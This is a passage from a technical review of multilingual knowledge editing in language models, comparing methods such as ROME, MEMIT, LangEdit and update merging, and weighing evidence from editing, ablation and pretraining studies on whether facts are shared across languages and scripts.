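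In their formula, the gap is smallest when α equals γ. Since γ hardly changed, staying between 0.22 and 0.49, training pushed α well past its best value. The gap grew in Urdu and Chinese, where success improved, and shrank slightly in German, where success fell. A larger gap should mean less success, so the formula predicts the wrong direction in all three languages. Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to carry-over, since success in English rose too, from 50.78% to 63.59%.

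The training also made some results worse. Accuracy on XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, fell by 4 to 8 percentage points in every language. With Gemma, ROME's success rate fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of language and layer tested.

Green, Gaschi and colleagues (2025), in *BabelEdits*, present a benchmark covering 60 languages that includes the different names each person, place or thing has within and across languages. Their editing method, BabelReFT, learns a small module for each such entity, which adjusts the model's internal vectors whenever any of the entity's names appears in a question. The method therefore relies on a list of names instead of the key overlap that ROME relies on. This ensures that the adjustment is applied, but not that it produces the right answer in every language. Green and colleagues found that BabelReFT carried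 edits across languages better than existing methods did, and that the model degraded much less after many edits in a row.

### Editing in every language at once

The direct solution is to edit each fact in every language, which supplies the missing k₂ and r₂. This should work if mismatched keys and residuals are the problem and the edits don't interfere with one another. It is no longer carry-over, though, because the fact has been edited in every query language.

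*Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (Sun, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LangEdit, which is designed to keep later edits from disturbing earlier ones. LangEdit inserts facts in batches of 100. Before each batch, it finds the directions that the keys of earlier edits don't use and projects the new update onto those directions. A later Chinese edit should then leave an earlier English one intact. AlphaEdit uses a similar projection but computes it only once.

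After 400 facts were inserted into Llama3-8B in each of six languages, LangEdit scored 82.54% on the edited questions and AlphaEdit 80.34%, compared with 31.15% for the unedited model. Most of the gain therefore comes from editing in every language, and LangEdit's new projection adds about two points. The projection does more to protect the model's other abilities. Average F1 on four multilingual tasks was 69.3 before editing, 66.24 after LangEdit and 60.59 after AlphaEdit.

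Sun and colleagues also tested edits that left out languages from a related group. One group was French and Spanish, and the other was English, German and Dutch. On questions in the omitted languages, the edited model scored 56–59%, compared with 30–32% for the unedited model. This is substantial carry-over from a weight edit, but only between closely related languages, and the scores are still far below those for languages included in the edit.

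Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, computed a separate update for each of 12 languages and then tried different ways of merging them. With 700 facts per language, this made 8,400 edits. These are the results for MEMIT on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the 12 languages and over reliability, generality, locality and portability:

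| How the updates are combined | Average score, % |
|---|---|
| Add the separate updates | 0.00 |
| Average the separate updates | 46.17 |
| Keep each update's strongest components, make them perpendicular, then add | 55.44 |
| Compute each update with the keys of all 12 languages in view, then add | 59.62 |
| No merging: edit and test one language at a time | 63.85 |

Adding the separate updates together destroyed the model. This limits what Hu and colleagues' near-perfect result from adding updates can show, since they tested only two languages and at most 1,000 facts. The method that scored 59.62% is algebraically the same as a single MEMIT edit containing all 8,400 requests. If keys from different languages had nothing in common, that edit would equal the sum of the separate updates. The keys must therefore overlap enough to change the result when all the requests are combined, even if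 the overlap for any one fact is small. The separate updates then partly repeat the same changes, so their sum probably overshoots. Sun and colleagues saw a milder failure with AlphaEdit in six languages, where adding separately computed updates scored 45.35%.

Lee and colleagues attribute the remaining difference between 59.62% and 63.85% to interference between languages. But the merged model contained 8,400 edits and each single-language model only 700, so the number of edits may explain some of the difference. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with a model that had 8,400 different facts inserted in one language.

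## What the failures show about how facts are stored

Failed edits are weak evidence by themselves that a model stores a separate copy of a fact for each language. Experiments that train a model on new facts or switch off parts of it give better evidence. They suggest that models share facts only partly between languages, and less so between languages with different scripts. Models do seem to retrieve facts in a similar way in different languages, and to select the language of the answer fairly late in processing.

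### Editing as a measuring instrument

A model that answers correctly in both English and Chinese might have one store or two. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, used editing to tell these apart. They built a dataset called CLIKE, with about 35,000 facts in 13 languages and 7 scripts, and computed two measures for each pair of languages:

- **Consistency:** of the facts that the model gets right in the first language, the share that it also gets right in the second.
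- **Representation sharing:** of the edits that succeed in the first language, the share that also produce the new, false answer in the second.

The second measure is carry-over, used here as a sign of a shared representation. For each language, they edited 500 facts that the model already got right, replacing each answer with a random one of the same type. The four main models, each with 7 billion parameters, were BLOOM (multilingual), Qwen (English and Chinese), and Mistral and Llama 2, which they class as English-only.

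The two measures differ most between languages with different scripts. BLOOM had the highest averages for these languages, with 36% for consistency but only 8.4% for sharing. Between languages with the same script, Mistral had the highest averages, 54.7% for consistency and 37.6% for sharing. The measures can also rank languages in opposite orders. Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian were more consistent with the Latin-script languages than with one another, but edits carried over better among the three. Extra training in a second language helped little. In a version of Llama 2 with additional Chinese training, only 4% of English edits reached Chinese and 2% of Chinese edits reached English.

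The four models got an average of 42.5% of the facts right in at least one language, but only 27.6% in their best language. Sharing every fact across languages could therefore raise accuracy in the best language by about half. Ifergan and colleagues give this gain as 53% in their text and 150% in their abstract. The lower figure matches their averages, and the higher one may be a slip, since 42.5 is about 150% of 27.6.

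Comparing 36% with 8.4% exaggerates the difference, because edits often fail on paraphrases in the same language too. An appendix to the 2024 preprint by Ifergan and colleagues makes it possible to check this. These are the results for English edits (new answer given, in %):

| Model | ROME, English | ROME, French | ROME, Chinese | Fine-tuning, English | Fine-tuning, French | Fine-tuning, Chinese |
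|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 44 | 25 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen | 81 | 51 | 3 | 27 | 17 | 1 |
| Mistral | 66 | 42 | 1 | 30 | 15 | 1 |
| Llama 2 | 62 | 54 | 2 | 22 | 18 | 1 |

With ROME, the difference between French and Chinese is far too large for weak editing to explain. But weak editing could explain the failures of fine-tuning, which on BLOOM produced the new answer for 99% of the exact prompts but only 6% of the English test questions. That gap doesn't show that BLOOM keeps a separate copy of each fact for every English phrasing. A failure in Chinese is therefore informative about how facts are stored only if the same edit works on English paraphrases.

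Ifergan and colleagues also found that the results from ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning correlate at 0.87. The three methods rank languages similarly by how much they share, but the amount of sharing differs between methods, as the table shows.

### Shared facts or shared spelling?

Ifergan and colleagues conclude that script is a dominant factor in how much two languages share. Tests without editing show a similar pattern. *ECLeKTic* (2025), a benchmark of knowledge transfer between languages, reports that Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred facts much better between languages with the same script. Its scores ranged from 23.5 (Portuguese to Japanese) to 100 (German to Indonesian).

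Languages with the same script spell many names alike. A German sentence about the Space Needle may contain the same tokens for the name as an English one, while a Chinese sentence contains 太空针塔. Better carry-over to German than to Chinese could therefore come from the shared name, even if the model learned the fact separately in each language.

CLIKE provides only indirect evidence on this. Birth and death years carried over well, which fits the spelling explanation because most languages can write them with the same digits. The names of authors and film directors carried over poorly, although Latin-script languages usually spell those the same way too. Facts with few possible answers, such as continents, also carried over well, but a model is more likely to give the new answer by chance when there are few to choose from.

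Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, separated tokens from everything else that distinguishes two languages. They trained models from scratch on two languages at once and mixed in documents about 2,048 invented facts, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then fitted a line to the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions in language A:

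accuracy in A = a + b_A N_A + b_B N_B

Here N_A and N_B are the numbers of times the fact appeared in each language. The ratio b_B / b_A is the value of seeing a fact once in the other language, compared with seeing it once in A. A ratio of 100% would mean that the language makes no difference, and 0% that nothing crosses over. These are the averages of the two directions for models with 360 million parameters:

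| Training text | Ratio, % |
|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 0.9 |
| English and Russian | 1.9 |
| Two copies of English with separate tokens | −2.6 |
| English, and Arabic written in Latin letters | −0.3 |
| English, and Arabic with each word mapped to an English one | 12.6 |
| The same, with the dictionary shuffled | 3.0 |

(The small negative values are effectively zero.)

In the third row, the second copy of English had the same grammar and vocabulary as the first and split words in the same places, but every token had a different number. That difference alone stopped facts from transferring between the two copies. When the copies shared half of each token's embedding (the vector that represents it at the input), the ratio rose to 82.7%.

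Writing Arabic in Latin letters didn't help, and mapping its words to random English ones helped only a little. Tokens with the same meaning in both languages seem to be what matters. The effect of script in the editing tests may therefore come largely from shared names and related words.

Tokens don't explain everything, since 12.6% is far from 100%. The mapping kept Arabic grammar and word order, and it only transliterated words missing from the dictionary, presumably including invented names like Cultramive. The models were also small. With 7 billion parameters, the English–Arabic ratio rose to 5.9%, although the ratio between the two copies of English stayed at about zero (−1.5%).

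A test on an existing English model supports the same conclusion. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, continued training the model on Persian text from which they had removed particular facts. Under the strictest removal, a large majority of the facts the model had learned in English did not transfer to Persian. When the wrong options in the test were easy to rule out, transfer looked much better than it was, because the model could pick the right answer by loose association.

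von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, instead looked for sharing by damaging the model. They trained models with a billion parameters on English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. For each fact that a model got right in both languages, they found the 100 MLP neurons that contributed most to the answer in each language. They then switched off one set at a time and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. Their score is

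(d_cross − b_cross) / (d_own − b_own)

where d_own is the drop from switching off the neurons found in the language of the question, and d_cross is the drop from switching off those found in the other language. The b terms are the drops from switching off neurons found for a different fact. Subtracting them matters because those neurons also did a lot of damage, presumably by disrupting recall in general.

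A score of 1 would mean that neurons found in the other language matter as much to the fact as those found in the language of the question. Depending on the tokenizer, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.61 for German, 0.34 to 0.56 for French and 0.10 to 0.33 for Arabic. So the languages share part of what produces the answer, but they share less when their scripts differ. Tokenizers with a larger share of Arabic vocabulary generally produced more sharing, which again suggests that tokens affect how much is shared.

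von Rad and colleagues used only facts whose answers have different spellings in the two languages, so identical answers cannot explain the higher scores for German and French. Identical subject names still could. The comparison also has only two language pairs on each side, so the difference may come from the particular languages rather than their scripts. And some of the shared neurons may stand for the answer in general, such as Germany, rather than for the fact that Germany has the largest population in a given region.

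### Evidence for sharing

Studies of individual neurons also find a mixture. In *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) compared which neurons in mBERT were active for the same fact in different languages. For a question about where William Pitt the Younger worked, the patterns were similar in English and German, and in Indonesian and Malay, but differed between the two pairs. In *Qualifying Knowledge and Knowledge Sharing in Multilingual Models*, Guerin and colleagues (2025) found neurons linked to factual answers that overlapped across as many as 10 languages, and suggest that these languages share part of the system for retrieving facts.

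Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, give the most detailed account of how such a system might work. They copied internal vectors from an English prompt into a prompt in another language and watched how the answer changed. For example, given the English prompt "France's capital is" and the Spanish prompt "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is"), they would replace the vector at the last token of the Spanish prompt with the English one from the same layer, then let the model continue.

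At some layers, the model then often answers "Berlin", in English. The copied vector must have carried the language of the answer, while the subject still came from the Spanish prompt. In a second experiment, the Spanish prompt asks for the official language of France. When the vector is copied from an earlier layer, the two decoder-only models, which are built like most current language models, often answer "París", in Spanish. This earlier vector carries what to look up (the capital) but not yet the language of the answer.

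Fierro and colleagues conclude that the model represents the subject and the relation largely independently of language, and that only the last step, extracting the answer, depends on the language. This is hard to reconcile with an entirely separate system for each language, but it does not establish that there is only one store. The model could look up "Germany" and "Alemania" in two different places and get back similar vectors, so that the English instruction would work on either one. The experiments also used only facts that the model already got right, many of which it may have learned in both languages.

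Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, likewise found that models work in a language-independent space through most layers and switch to the language of the answer in the final ones. Errors often arise during that switch, even when the model answers correctly in other languages. Bypassing computations in the final layers made answers more accurate and consistent. A wrong answer in Chinese therefore doesn't always mean the model failed to find the fact.

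Evidence from training suggests that only a few facts cross between languages. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tracked how well OLMo-7B recalled 1,197 facts in 12 languages during its training. They estimated how common each fact was by counting the documents that mention both its subject and its answer. Across all the languages, the logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer.

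A simple cut-off on how often a fact appears in Chinese text correctly predicted whether the model could recall it in Chinese 75% of the time. This suggests that facts do not pass freely between languages. Otherwise, a fact that is common in English would be available in Chinese however rare it is there. The same method was right only 60–64% of the time for French, Spanish, Catalan and Turkish, which all use the Latin script. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is because many of the rarer facts reached these languages from English. They found that such transfer was limited and mostly involved relations between named entities, as one would expect if shared names help facts transfer. The counts are also less exact for these languages, because a pair like "France" and "Paris" could come from English text or text in the other language.

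### What a failed edit can prove

If an edit fails to carry over to another language, that suggests the model stores the fact separately for each language only if the edit changed the stored fact, which it may not have. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the layer where a fact appears to be located is a poor guide to which layer is best to edit. An edit might leave the original fact untouched and add something that overrides the old answer when the question is in English. Its failure in Chinese would then not show how many copies of the fact the model has.

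This objection still stands even though Ifergan and colleagues' three methods agree, because all three change the middle layers. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed interactions elsewhere in the model. Fierro and colleagues found that later MLPs also help extract the answer in multilingual models, and recommend that editing methods target those as well.

The failures support a conclusion only about the edited layers, where English and Chinese names for the same thing produce mostly different keys. The two names may still lead to the same information in another layer.

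A second problem is that ROME chooses the value an edit inserts so that the model produces a particular answer word. A Chinese edit has to produce 巴黎 rather than "Paris", so it could insert a different value even if the model had stored the original fact only once. The nearly perpendicular edits that Hu and colleagues found are therefore poor evidence for separate storage.

The difference in answer words is probably not the main reason for the mismatch, because Verma and colleagues also found a large mismatch between two English phrasings with the same answer. Since the mismatch also occurs within one language, it is even weaker evidence that the model stores facts separately for each language.

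Years could provide a cleaner test, because English and Chinese can write them with the same digits. If edits to birth years reached Chinese much more often than edits to cities, the difference between the two languages' words for the answer would be a large part of the problem. Ifergan and colleagues found that years carry over well, but their breakdown combines all the language pairs, so the success may come mostly from languages that share a script.

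Neither objection applies to Gaber and colleagues' experiment, because it used ordinary training, which can change every layer and doesn't require anyone to choose a vector for the new answer. The objections don't apply to von Rad and colleagues' test either, because it doesn't insert an answer. The conclusion that languages with different scripts share less of their factual knowledge therefore still holds, at least for fairly small models, but it is supported more by these experiments than by failed edits.

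Similar caution applies to edits that do carry over to another language. An English edit about the Space Needle might change the German answer only because the name is the same in both languages, even if the model had learned that answer separately from German text. A subject like Germany, which is "Deutschland" in German, would be a better test.
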